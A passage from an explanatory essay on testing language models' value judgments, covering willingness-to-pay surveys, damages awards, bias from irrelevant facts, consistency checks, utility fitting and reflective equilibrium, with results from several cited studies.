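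Alexander and Kling asked six models about each of the resulting nine scenarios, at ten yearly taxes from $20 to $3,000 and at household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. They asked every question ten times, which gave 2,700 votes per model and 16,200 in all. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Each model acted as an adviser to a family of four and ended its answer with a Yes or No vote. This role makes failures easier to interpret, because a person willing to pay less for strictly more clean water may be confused or have odd tastes, but an adviser who recommends this has made a mistake.

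A vote is not a value, so Alexander and Kling had to work one out. Suppose a model votes yes ten times out of ten at a tax of $500, eight times at $1,000 and four times at $1,500. They would put its willingness to pay at $1,500, the first tax at which fewer than half the votes are yes. As a second measure, they fitted a smooth curve to the votes:

share voting yes = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β × tax)))

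When the tax equals α/β, the exponent is zero and the share of yes votes is one half, so α/β is the estimated value. Neither measure works if a model votes yes at every tax, because the share never drops below one half.

That happened with the two weakest models. At an income of $75,000, Haiku voted yes in all 600 votes on single watersheds, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000, while Terra did so 8% of the time and Sonnet 5 never did. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o were sensitive to the tax when the watershed was far away but recommended nearly any tax for the family's own watershed. Some of these yes votes may reflect a tendency to agree or to choose the last option, since the prompt always listed No first and Alexander and Kling have not yet tested the reverse order. When they asked for the highest acceptable tax instead, Haiku's median answers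 never exceeded $1,650, which contradicts its yes votes at $3,000.

In the scope tests, the models valued the Level 2 policy below the Level 3 policy only once, by an amount that could be noise. They valued a distant watershed below the family's own in all 33 comparisons that could be scored. But Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region below the local watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons. Judging by the fitted curves, GPT-4o's failures could be chance, but one of Sonnet 4.5's could not. For a family with an income of $35,000, Sonnet 4.5 valued the Level 3 policy at $1,620 a year for the local watershed and only $919 for the whole region. It may have responded more to the word "local" than to what the policy would clean up.

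Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every theoretical test that could be scored. Values also rose with income for all the models, and never fell in 69 comparisons. But some of these tests were easy to pass. If a model would pay more than $3,000 for both of two goods, Alexander and Kling couldn't score the comparison, and if it would pay that much only for the larger good, it passed automatically. Haiku said yes to nearly everything, so it had few chances to fail. Counting only failures would make Haiku look better than it should, so a benchmark should first require that a model's votes respond to price.

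The newest models' values were much higher than people's:

| Yearly value at $75,000 income | Human mean | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3, own watershed | $217 | $1,220 | $1,184 |
| Level 3, distant watershed | $95 | $485 | $541 |
| Level 3, whole region | $207 | $1,058 | $1,747 |
| Level 2, own watershed | $492 | $1,808 | $3,156 |
| Level 2, distant watershed | $225 | $651 | $801 |
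| Level 2, whole region | $463 | $1,753 | $3,156 |

(The values of $3,156 come from extending the fitted curve beyond the highest tax.)

Across all nine scenarios, Sonnet 5's values average about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. Their rankings of the scenarios by value are much closer to the human ranking, with correlations of about .87 for Sonnet 5 and about .80 for Terra. People also valued improvements to the whole region slightly less than improvements to their own watershed, as Sonnet 5 did for two of the three improvements, but all these gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

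For the Level 3 policy, for instance, people gave $207 for the region and $217 for their own watershed, and Sonnet 5 gave $1,058 and $1,220. Sonnet 5 still passed the main test, which can only register differences as large as a step between two taxes. (The human figures are a rough comparison, since respondents' own watersheds varied in size.)

High values aren't necessarily wrong, because nobody knows whether the human means are right. But the response to income is also much steeper than in people. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage by which a value rises when income rises by 1%. Studies of people usually find an elasticity well below one, while the two newest models had elasticities between 1.0 and 2.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, raising a family's income from $35,000 to $75,000 would raise its willingness to pay by 46%. With an elasticity of 2.2, it would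 multiply it by more than five. Either result would pass a test of only whether willingness to pay rises with income.

### One injury in several versions

The same method works for damages. Suppose a van owned by a little-known local delivery firm hits a man of 40, who loses the sight in one eye and is in pain for six months. A tester asks a system for his general damages, then changes one fact at a time and asks again in a new conversation each time.

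| Change to the case | Expected general damages | Basis for the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| The pain lasts 18 months | Higher | Jury instructions tell jurors to compensate pain |
| He also breaks a wrist | At least as high | The new injury includes the old one |
| His name is Jamal instead of Greg | Unchanged | Equal treatment regardless of race |
| The van belongs to a world-famous company | Unchanged | Compensation depends on his loss, not on who pays |

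The broken wrist is a scope test, and hardly anyone would dispute which way the answer should move. But adding an injury also lengthens the case file, and length alone can affect a model's answer. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a longer description of a harbour view nearly doubled the willingness to pay implied by Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A careful tester would therefore include a version with an equally long passage about something irrelevant, such as the weather that day.

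A name can unintentionally convey relevant information. If it suggests that the injured person is a woman or was born in the 1940s, a system might adjust its answer for how long that person will live with the injury. Stating the person's age and sex in every version rules out this explanation for differences between answers.

The defendant's wealth is harder to classify. The usual view is that it doesn't matter for compensation, because losing an eye is the same loss whether the company that caused the accident is rich or poor. For punitive damages, one can argue that wealth does matter, because a sum that would ruin a small firm would barely affect a large one. Participants in the Texas experiment seem to have thought so, since they awarded about twice as much against large firms. But any firm deciding whether to fit a $50 safety guard, rich or poor, should compare that cost with the damages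 it expects to avoid. Wealth might therefore be irrelevant even to punitive damages if their purpose is to deter accidents, but not if it is to make the punishment hurt. A tester should at least ask for the two kinds of damages separately, because a single total doesn't show which of them wealth affected.

The tester has to decide in each case which facts should count. If the question is what a court would award, the tester follows the law. If a user wants to know what is fair, the tester has to rely on moral principles that most people accept, and leave out facts when people disagree about whether they should count.

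It also takes many runs to show that an irrelevant fact doesn't change the answer. Suppose a system's awards for one version have a standard deviation of 20%. With ten runs of each version, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 9%, so the test would usually miss a 10% reduction caused by a name. With 200 runs of each, the standard error is 2%. The test also has to vary relevant facts, because a system that awards $500,000 in every case would pass a test that varied only irrelevant ones.

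Severity ratings vary less than dollar awards, but they may respond less to changes in a case. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine models rated how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose sums of up to £12. When they saw one sum at a time, their ratings grew in proportion to the sum raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37, depending on the model. At 0.37, doubling the sum strengthens the rating by 29%, and at 0.01 by less than 1%. If models rate injuries similarly, tripling the months of pain might barely change the rating.

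### Facts that should make no difference

Posner and Saran's experiment on the damages cap also tested whether irrelevant facts affected the answer. Different versions made a party a paramedic or a drug dealer, or had someone inherit a small house or a large estate. GPT-5 chose the same state's law regardless. But the only possible answers were Kansas and Nebraska, so the test would have missed any influence too weak to reverse the choice, whereas asking for a sum of money can reveal smaller effects.

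In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (March 2026), Liu had five models read about employees who accused a company of discrimination, then asked the models for sums of money. The case was loosely based on a real one against Goldman Sachs. Some versions named an ordinary company and others a prestigious one, with the rest of the case unchanged. Liu aimed for ten usable answers per version and averaged them.

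| Model | Ordinary company | Prestigious company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | $13.9m | $21.8m | 1.6 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | $12.5m | $24.8m | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $8.5m | $17.2m | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $11.9m | $25.1m | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $24.3m | $74.5m | 3.1 |

(Liu's text gives the lowest ratio as 1.46, but the averages imply 1.57.)

Every model awarded more against the prestigious company. Liu calls this a halo effect, which usually means letting one impressive trait influence unrelated judgments, although here prestige hurt the company. Liu compares the models' ratios with a ratio of 3 from an analysis of human verdicts and concludes that the models reduced the bias by roughly 25%. Since a ratio of 1 would mean no bias, it makes more sense to compare how far the ratios exceed 1. The models' ratios exceed it by about 1.15 on average, compared with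 2 for people, which is a reduction of around 40%.

Awards also differed greatly between models. Gemini awarded nearly three times as much as Claude against the ordinary company and more than four times as much against the prestigious one. Individual runs varied even more, from $20 million to $325 million for Gemini and from $8 million to $35 million for ChatGPT 5 Thinking. Gemini's $325 million award must have been against the prestigious company, because its ten awards against the ordinary company averaged $24.3 million and so total only $243 million. The other nine awards against the prestigious company average about $47 million, and without the $325 million award, the ratio between Gemini's averages for the two companies falls from 3.1 to 1.9. All five models awarded more against the prestigious company, which is decent evidence that prestige raised awards, but there is little evidence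 that Gemini was much more biased than the rest.

Prestige may also have been partly relevant. People at a famous bank probably earn more than people at an ordinary firm, so they lose more when discrimination costs them a promotion. Unless the case file specifies the lost pay, a higher award could reasonably reflect that difference. The models might also have included an amount to punish the company, and whether a company's wealth should affect that amount is contested.

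In another, cleaner test of Liu's, five models rated the moral character of Lucia, a student who lent a classmate her iPad. In one version, the classmate then broke it. The breakage has no bearing on Lucia's character, yet all five models rated her higher in that version, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale. People raised their ratings by 0.5 points in the comparable experiment. A system with this tendency might also find people more believable just because they were injured.

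Larger tests have had similar results. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) introduces a benchmark with 177,100 versions of case facts that vary 65 legally irrelevant factors. The paper reports inconsistency and bias in almost all the models tested, most of which were small or mid-sized models that don't reason at length before answering.

Even a fact from outside the case can affect a model's answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories about things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before moral questions. The small model Llama 3.2 3B was about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the clearly right action after an unpleasant story than with no story. But compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered this likelihood by at most 9 points in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from having any story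 there. By contrast, when judging other people's behaviour, Gemma 3 4B was 53 points more likely to call it wrong after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. The same kind of test could include a lawyer's arbitrary demand.

A system can also react too strongly to a relevant fact. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform. When the researchers spelled out the harm that a ban would prevent, people shifted moderately towards it, but some models completely reversed their preference. These models moved in the right direction, so they would get full marks on a benchmark that scored only direction.

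### Confusing one kind of value with another

The price of a watch doesn't depend on whether someone nearby is being cruel. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral, economic and grammatical value apart. They wrote 17 sentences about deeds that ranged from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling counterfeit cancer medicine. They then added objects of different prices. For example, a nurse at the kidney donation might wear a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega. In another set, they added grammatical errors instead.

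Models rated each sentence's economic value from −10, for something worth almost nothing, to +10, for something worth over $1 million. Ideally, these ratings would follow the object's retail price and have almost no relation to the morality of the deed.

| Model | Correlation with retail price | Correlation with people's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | .81 | .14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | .78 | .28 |
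| GPT-5.4 Nano | .61 | .46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .30 | .73 |

Qwen's economic ratings followed morality much more closely than price. It also rated a sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 for grammar and one about paying for clean water 9.29, though both were grammatically correct. Moral ratings, however, hardly depended on price or grammar. The larger closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Google, did not confuse grammar with morality, but some still confused price with morality.

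To find the cause, Cho and colleagues examined the internal activity of three open models. They found a pattern that distinguishes good deeds from bad ones and reversed it while the models rated prices. The correlation between Qwen's ratings and retail prices then rose from .20 to as much as .55, which suggests that moral information had been interfering with its price ratings.

The grammar results are more convincing than those for economic value. People rated the same sentences for grammar and morality, and their two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (.05). For economic value, Cho and colleagues used retail prices as the answer key and didn't ask people to do the task. When a sentence mentions both a watch and saving a life with a donated kidney, a person asked for its economic value might also have been unsure which to price.

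In damages, this kind of confusion would mean mixing up compensation and punishment. A tester could describe the same blinding injury twice, caused once by a driver who misjudges a bend and once by a driver who rams someone on purpose, and ask only how much compensation is due. A system that makes this mistake would award more in the second version because the driver behaved worse. But a deliberate attack might also distress the injured person more, which would justify some increase. The tester can avoid that problem by instead changing the driver's conduct in an unrelated matter, such as cheating on taxes.

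### How a system could pass without good judgment

A crude formula can pass all four tests on the man hit by the van. A system that awards $200,000 per injury plus $5,000 per month of pain would give him $230,000 for the eye, $290,000 if the pain lasts 18 months and $430,000 if he also breaks a wrist. His name and the company's fame would not change the award. But the formula would also give $230,000 for a broken toe with six months of pain. Alexander and Kling raise the same concern about their own tests, which a model could pass by recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it with distance.

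Harder variants can expose such formulas. If the man was already blind in the other eye, the accident leaves him completely blind and the award should be much higher, but the formula still gives $230,000. Each new variant rules out more formulas. A system that passes hundreds of variants might still be following rules, but the rules would have to be good.

The expected directions are themselves value judgments. When the New York appeals court reduced the award for a lost eye, it noted that the man was 61. A tester who agrees that older people should receive less for future suffering would call that a correct response to age, while someone who thinks an eye is worth the same at any age would call it bias. Shaw and colleagues had to make similar decisions, such as leaving out stories about a death in the family because grief might excuse someone from their usual duties. Testers can at least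 state their expectations in advance, as Alexander and Kling did for their tests of income and of the whole region. People also only need to agree on a direction, which is much easier than agreeing on an amount.

Finally, models may have learned about the tests during training. Alexander and Kling withheld the published name of the water-quality scale so that models would be less likely to recognise the survey, but a model trained on enough economics could still recognise a scope test. Changing a name from Greg to Jamal is an even more familiar test, and a system could learn to ignore names yet still award less to a man from a poor neighbourhood. Testers therefore need new cases and less obvious cues, and they need to present each version in a separate conversation so that the system can't compare them.

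## Testing whether answers are consistent with one another

Every responsiveness test depends on the tester's opinion about which facts should change an answer. A consistency test avoids most disputes over that opinion because it checks only whether a system's answers to related questions contradict one another. If a system awards more for a lost eye than for a lost thumb and later does the opposite, a tester can count a contradiction without deciding which injury is worse.

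### Four checks and a violation rate

The simplest check is to describe the same case in different words and see whether the award changes. A tester can also ask which of two injured people deserves more, then swap the order in which they appear and see whether the answer changes. A transitivity check uses three people. If the system says that A deserves more than B, and B more than C, it should also say that A deserves more than C. Finally, a tester can ask the system to set an award for each person separately and check that the person it called more deserving gets the larger award.

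The usual score is a violation rate, the number of contradictions divided by the number of checks that could have revealed one. Suppose a system, in separate conversations, awards $500,000 for a lost eye, $350,000 for a lost thumb, $300,000 for a facial scar and $50,000 for a broken wrist. The tester then asks which injury in each pair deserves more, presenting each pair in both orders.

| Pair | Choice in this order | Choice in reverse order |
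|---|---|---|
| Eye, thumb | Eye | Eye |
| Eye, scar | Scar | Scar |
| Eye, wrist | Eye | Eye |
| Thumb, scar | Thumb | Thumb |
| Thumb, wrist | Thumb | Thumb |
| Scar, wrist | Scar | Wrist |

Reversing the order changed the choice in one of the six pairs, a violation rate of 17%. The other five pairs have a stable winner, but in one of them the choice contradicts the prices. The system picks the scar over the eye but awards more money for the eye, so the contradiction rate is 20%. The four injuries also form four sets of three. The tester can't score the two sets that contain both the scar and the wrist, because that pair has no stable winner. In one of the other two sets, the eye beats the thumb, the thumb beats the scar and the scar beats the eye. This cycle makes the transitivity violation rate 50%.

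Two sets are far too few to judge a system by, and the cycle rate also needs a baseline. Three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a system that chose at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. A system that always picked the injury listed first would fail every reversal and leave no sets of three to score. A tester should therefore report the rates together, along with the number of checks behind each.

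These checks still require a little judgment, because someone has to decide that two descriptions mean the same thing. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels even deny that "worse than" is always transitive. Two years of pain may be worse than one year of slightly stronger pain, and four years of still milder pain may be worse again. If "worse than" were always transitive, enough of these steps would make centuries of mild discomfort worse than a year of agony, but many people would choose the discomfort. Courts can't act on this view, though, because awards are numbers, and "greater than" is always transitive for numbers.

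### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed consistency tests for systems whose decisions people can't grade, such as chess programs that play better than any human. Each test uses questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, rotating a chessboard that has no pawns and no possibility of castling doesn't change who is winning. If a program's evaluation changes, at least one of its two evaluations is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

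"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested whether Leela Chess Zero evaluates equivalent boards the same way, using 200,000 positions. The program scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. So a system can be far better than any person at a task and still occasionally give badly inconsistent answers.

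The language models tested on forecasting did much worse. The table gives the share of checks in which each model's answers were seriously inconsistent.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite should have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question shouldn't change the probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecast records and running totals should move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
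| Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues asked one question four times in identical words and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the serious rewording failures. When they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, its failure rate on opposite questions fell to 2.9%, but its failure rate on reworded questions rose to 17.3%. Training a model to pass one published check may therefore not make it more consistent in general, and benchmark designers should keep some of their checks secret.

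The bail experiment by Fluri and colleagues is closer to a value judgment. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then to versions of the same suspects with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases, or 5%, it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. The researchers think this rate is fairly low because each file contained only a few facts, which let the model follow a simple rule. The model could apply such a rule consistently even if it were a bad way to decide bail.

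Fluri and colleagues assume that a correct answer exists even when nobody knows it. People dispute whether this is true of compensation, but much of the reasoning still applies. If a system awards $300,000 for a lost eye under one wording and $700,000 under another, at least one award misses the target by $200,000 or more, whatever the target is. In general, the larger error is at least half the gap between the answers. This doesn't hold if the target is a range wide enough to include both awards, but even then, two people with the same injury would receive very different sums because of how someone phrased their case.

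### Cases judged alone and side by side

People tend to fail one of these checks in a predictable way. Most people say that an eagle is large and a cabin is small, although they know that a cabin is bigger than an eagle, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) argues that people judge wrongdoing the same way, comparing a fraud with other frauds and an injury with other injuries.

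They tested this with 1,035 people in Texas who were eligible for jury service. Each person read a pair of punitive damages cases, one about a physical injury and one about a financial loss. In one pair, a five-year-old girl had swallowed allergy pills from a bottle falsely labelled as childproof, and a carmaker had sold 1,000 luxury cars to a leasing company without disclosing that it had repainted them. Each firm made about $150 million a year and already owed $500,000 in compensation. Participants judged one case alone, then read the other, said whether it deserved more, less or the same punishment, and judged it too.

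Averaged over three such pairs, the median award for a physical injury was $1 million when people saw the case alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial case. The awards for financial losses didn't change significantly. Ratings of deserved punishment on a scale from 0 to 8 shifted in the same way, so the money scale can't fully explain the change.

A shift of this size can reverse the order of two awards. Suppose people award $1.5 million against the carmaker (an invented figure) whether they judge that case alone or alongside the child's. The award for the repainted cars is then larger than the award for the poisoned child when separate juries hear the cases, but smaller when one jury hears both.

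Judging a case second doesn't fully explain the increase, because the financial awards didn't rise. But the procedure may have exaggerated it, because participants had to say which case deserved more punishment just before they named a sum. Anyone who had awarded $1.5 million over the cars and then said that the child's case was worse could hardly award $1 million for it. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size.

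Theodore Eisenberg, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Martin Wells looked for the same effect in real trials. They reasoned that judges, who hear many kinds of cases, should behave more like people who compare cases. The ratio of punitive damages to compensation was about the same in jury awards whether or not someone had suffered a bodily injury, but in judges' awards it was far higher when someone had. This fits the theory, but Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) note in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* that there is no direct evidence that judges spontaneously compare different kinds of cases.

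Deciding whether the separate or the joint judgment should count is harder. Sunstein and colleagues think that most people trust their judgments more when they can see more cases. This is persuasive for the ranking of cases. It matters that one company hurt a child and the other hurt a business, and people seem to give this too little weight when they see only one of the cases. The legal scholar Mark Kelman objected that a wider view doesn't always produce better judgments, and Sunstein and colleagues replied that they had never claimed it did.

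A joint judgment also depends on who picks the comparison. Sunstein and colleagues point out that the deaths of buffaloes may seem minor next to human deaths but serious next to damaged plants, so a single comparison can mislead as easily as none. The best way to rank cases is probably to judge many different kinds together. Neither joint nor separate judgments are a good guide to the dollar amount, since another set of comparisons could change it again.

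An odd pattern of amounts can also be consistent. Sunstein and colleagues report that, around 2001, the maximum US federal penalty was $7,000 for a serious breach of workplace safety rules and $25,000 for a frivolous claim to a trade secret about hazardous chemicals. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation, replied that such gaps can make sense if state law adds penalties for one offence or if the government enforces one rule more often. A tester who compares awards across different kinds of cases has to hold facts like these constant.

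Chatbots usually judge one case at a time, so users get judgments made without comparison to other cases. A tester can have a system assign dollar amounts to a mixed set of injuries, frauds and libels in separate conversations, then ask it to rank the whole set together. Each pair of cases whose order differs between the dollar amounts and the ranking counts as a violation of consistency.

### Whether a model has one set of preferences

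If a model's choices are consistent enough, a single utility function can summarise them by assigning a number to every option so that the model prefers the option with the higher number. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to fit such functions to 23 language models. The models chose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500 that included receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike.

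Because models don't always give the same answer, Mazeika and colleagues treated the value of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

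The fit improved as models got larger, and the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest ones. That is far below the 25% that random choices would give, but many of the comparisons were easy, such as ranking a kayak above an asteroid strike, which takes no subtle values. Mazeika and colleagues also asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model swayed by order would look undecided rather than inconsistent.

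Other researchers found much less stable preferences. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared what four models said about general principles with what they chose in specific situations, and found that a minor change in the prompt's format could often reverse a choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes the cultural preferences of leading models as "surprisingly erratic". Mazeika and colleagues had tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for this kind of instability, and found that their fitted values hardly changed across languages, typing errors and option labels. The results may differ partly because the groups measured different things, since small shifts can reverse many close choices while leaving the overall ranking of 500 very different outcomes much the same.

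*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), is the most direct challenge to the idea that a single utility function describes a model's preferences. They took every pair among 50 people and asked seven open models which of the two a runaway car should kill. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

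They also tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Nearly all the models violated this condition by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. This doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their formula allows such violations when some outcomes have noisier values than others, though it does rule out a true cycle like the athlete's.

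Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each of which is consistent. Suppose it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Voters split equally among these rankings would produce the same cycle in an election.

The estimated number of rankings in a model's answers about the runaway car ranged from one (Gemma 4 31B) to almost five (DeepSeek-R1 14B). Several rankings can be a sign of competing moral views, but also of several kinds of confusion. The same method found about three rankings in DeepSeek's answers about which American city has more people, and almost five in OLMo 3 7B's, even though city populations have only one correct order.

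*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the prices that models estimate agree with their comparisons between options. Suppose a model is given a traveller's preferences and estimates that the traveller would pay at most $400 for one flight and $550 for a more convenient one. The tickets cost $300 and $400. By these estimates, the first flight is worth $100 more than its price and the second $150 more, so the second could cost another $50 before the traveller stopped preferring it. If the model answers $120 when asked directly how much more the second flight could cost, it contradicts its own estimates.

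Ford and colleagues ran this check on six models, using questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They averaged repeated answers to each question so that random variation would mostly cancel, and still found large contradictions, particularly between prices and comparisons. They point out that passing wouldn't show that a model understood the traveller, because it could misjudge every price in a consistent way. The same test would work for damages. A tester could ask for separate awards for the loss of an eye and the loss of a thumb, and then ask how much larger the award for the eye should be.

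A model's apparent values can also depend on the length of its answers. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave five small models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating one's food. They inferred each model's values from its choices in short answers, and from the values that came up early in long answers, where they had told the model to put its favourite arguments first. The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly.

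Part of that gap may come from using two different measures. But preferences also correlated weakly between long answers of different lengths, where the measure was the same. The correlation was stronger between answers with ten and twenty arguments than between either of those and answers with five. The models had at most nine billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's leading systems. Still, it suggests that a benchmark that asks only for a number could misjudge a chatbot that writes its users a page of advice.

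### Training a model on answers that fit together

If inconsistency is evidence of error, making a model more consistent might also make it more accurate. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this by training models on labels that they had produced themselves. A label might say, for instance, that a solution to a maths problem is true or false. The method chooses labels according to a score:

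score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the labels. If the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −10.5, and if it gives each only 0.6, the sum is about −51. The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Without a penalty for contradictions, the method could label every solution true, which would make the labels very predictable. The penalty prevents this because two different answers to one problem can't both be right.

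Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the program searches step by step:

1. It labels a few examples at random, usually eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.
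5. After many rounds, it trains the model on the finished labels.

The program can return to an example and change its label, which limits the effect of early mistakes. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

| Task | Accuracy with the method's labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
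| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

On the first three tasks, the method did almost as well as training on correct answers. People guessed the bloggers' sex correctly only about 60% of the time, so the method recovered knowledge that human labellers couldn't have supplied.

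The last task is the closest to a value judgment and the only one without ground truth. Its reference answers were majority votes among four people. The result shows that a model can recover a consensus without being given it, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the consensus is right.

Wen and colleagues also found a task on which the method failed. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked a model to judge which of two poems was better. The method did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned connected good poetry with the sun. The method can only bring out ideas that are already prominent in the model.

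In maths, correctness is the prominent idea and explains all the labels, but several ideas could explain labels that say which of two people deserves more compensation. The labels could follow the severity of the injuries, the size of past awards or the victims' incomes. Each of these patterns makes the labels predictable from one another, and none produces a contradiction. A search for consistent labels would tend to settle on whichever pattern is easiest for the model to predict, and without an answer key, nobody could check whether it was the right one.

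*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats a pretrained model as the best available approximation to the process that generated the data, and argues that preferring coherent answers keeps training from fitting accidental patterns in a small set of examples. Text about factual questions contains much evidence of what is true, but text about compensation is mostly evidence of what people and courts have said. Making a model more coherent in this way might therefore only make it a better guide to convention.

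### Coherence as a guide to being right

The best case for trusting coherence on moral questions comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes a method that starts from considered judgments, which people make confidently when they are neither upset nor likely to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that explain these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure, and they continue until all the principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

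Suppose a juror believes that compensation should depend only on what the injured person has lost. She also feels that a man blinded by a drunk driver should receive more than a man blinded in an unavoidable accident. She could give up the feeling, or decide that it is about punishment and belongs in a separate award. Either way, her new position is better supported because she has found a conflict and thought it through.

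Defenders of this method point out that nobody has an alternative. People can't set aside all their moral judgments and compare them with the moral facts, just as they can't justify the rules of logic without using logic. Agreement among judgments can also be real evidence. The philosopher C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to witnesses who independently tell the same story. If three witnesses are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the chance that they are right when all three agree is

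0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 77%

But the calculation only helps if the witnesses are better than chance. If each is right 50% of the time, their agreement is no evidence for their answer, and if each is right 40% of the time, their agreement makes it less likely to be right. The witnesses must also be independent, and a single model's answers aren't, because they all come from the same training.

The main objection is that many incompatible sets of judgments are each coherent. If a system's awards are consistent with one another, they remain consistent when all of them are multiplied by ten. Even a system that always awarded more for milder injuries would pass every transitivity check. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted preferences implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the exact ratio is shaky because it depends on a curve fitted to the model's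 choices. Making those preferences more consistent would not make them fairer.

One reply is that reflective equilibrium doesn't accept just any coherent set of judgments, since it has to start from considered ones. This excludes the system that pays more for milder injuries, because hardly anyone would start from that view. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath answer that someone could be calm, disinterested and confident in making a monstrous judgment, and that the method would then use it as a starting point.

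Norman Daniels had argued in 1979, long before their objection, for a wider equilibrium that includes scientific and social theories as well as moral judgments. A set of awards that gave Black patients less because they supposedly feel less pain would fail this wider test, because the claim about pain is false. But facts can't rule out every rival set of awards, since two people could agree on all the facts and principles and still disagree about whether an eye is worth $300,000 or $700,000.

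People who start from different judgments might also converge if they reflected for long enough. Rawls left open whether they would. One reason for doubt is that the shifts in Sunstein and colleagues' experiment suggest people may not have a consistent system of moral intuitions to uncover. If they don't, reaching equilibrium means deciding which intuitions to give up, and different people could reasonably give up different ones. Sunstein and colleagues also say that coherence is "not a trumping value" and that an incoherent legal system can be better than a coherent but unjust one.

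A tester may learn more from how a system resolves a contradiction than from how rarely it contradicts itself. The tester could show the system that it awarded more in a case about repainted cars than in one about a poisoned child, and ask it to reconsider. The system might say that harm to a child matters more than harm to a business, and then apply that reason to new cases. If it merely changed whichever award the tester mentioned last, its answers would become consistent without a good reason.

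## Scoring the same models against all three kinds of benchmark

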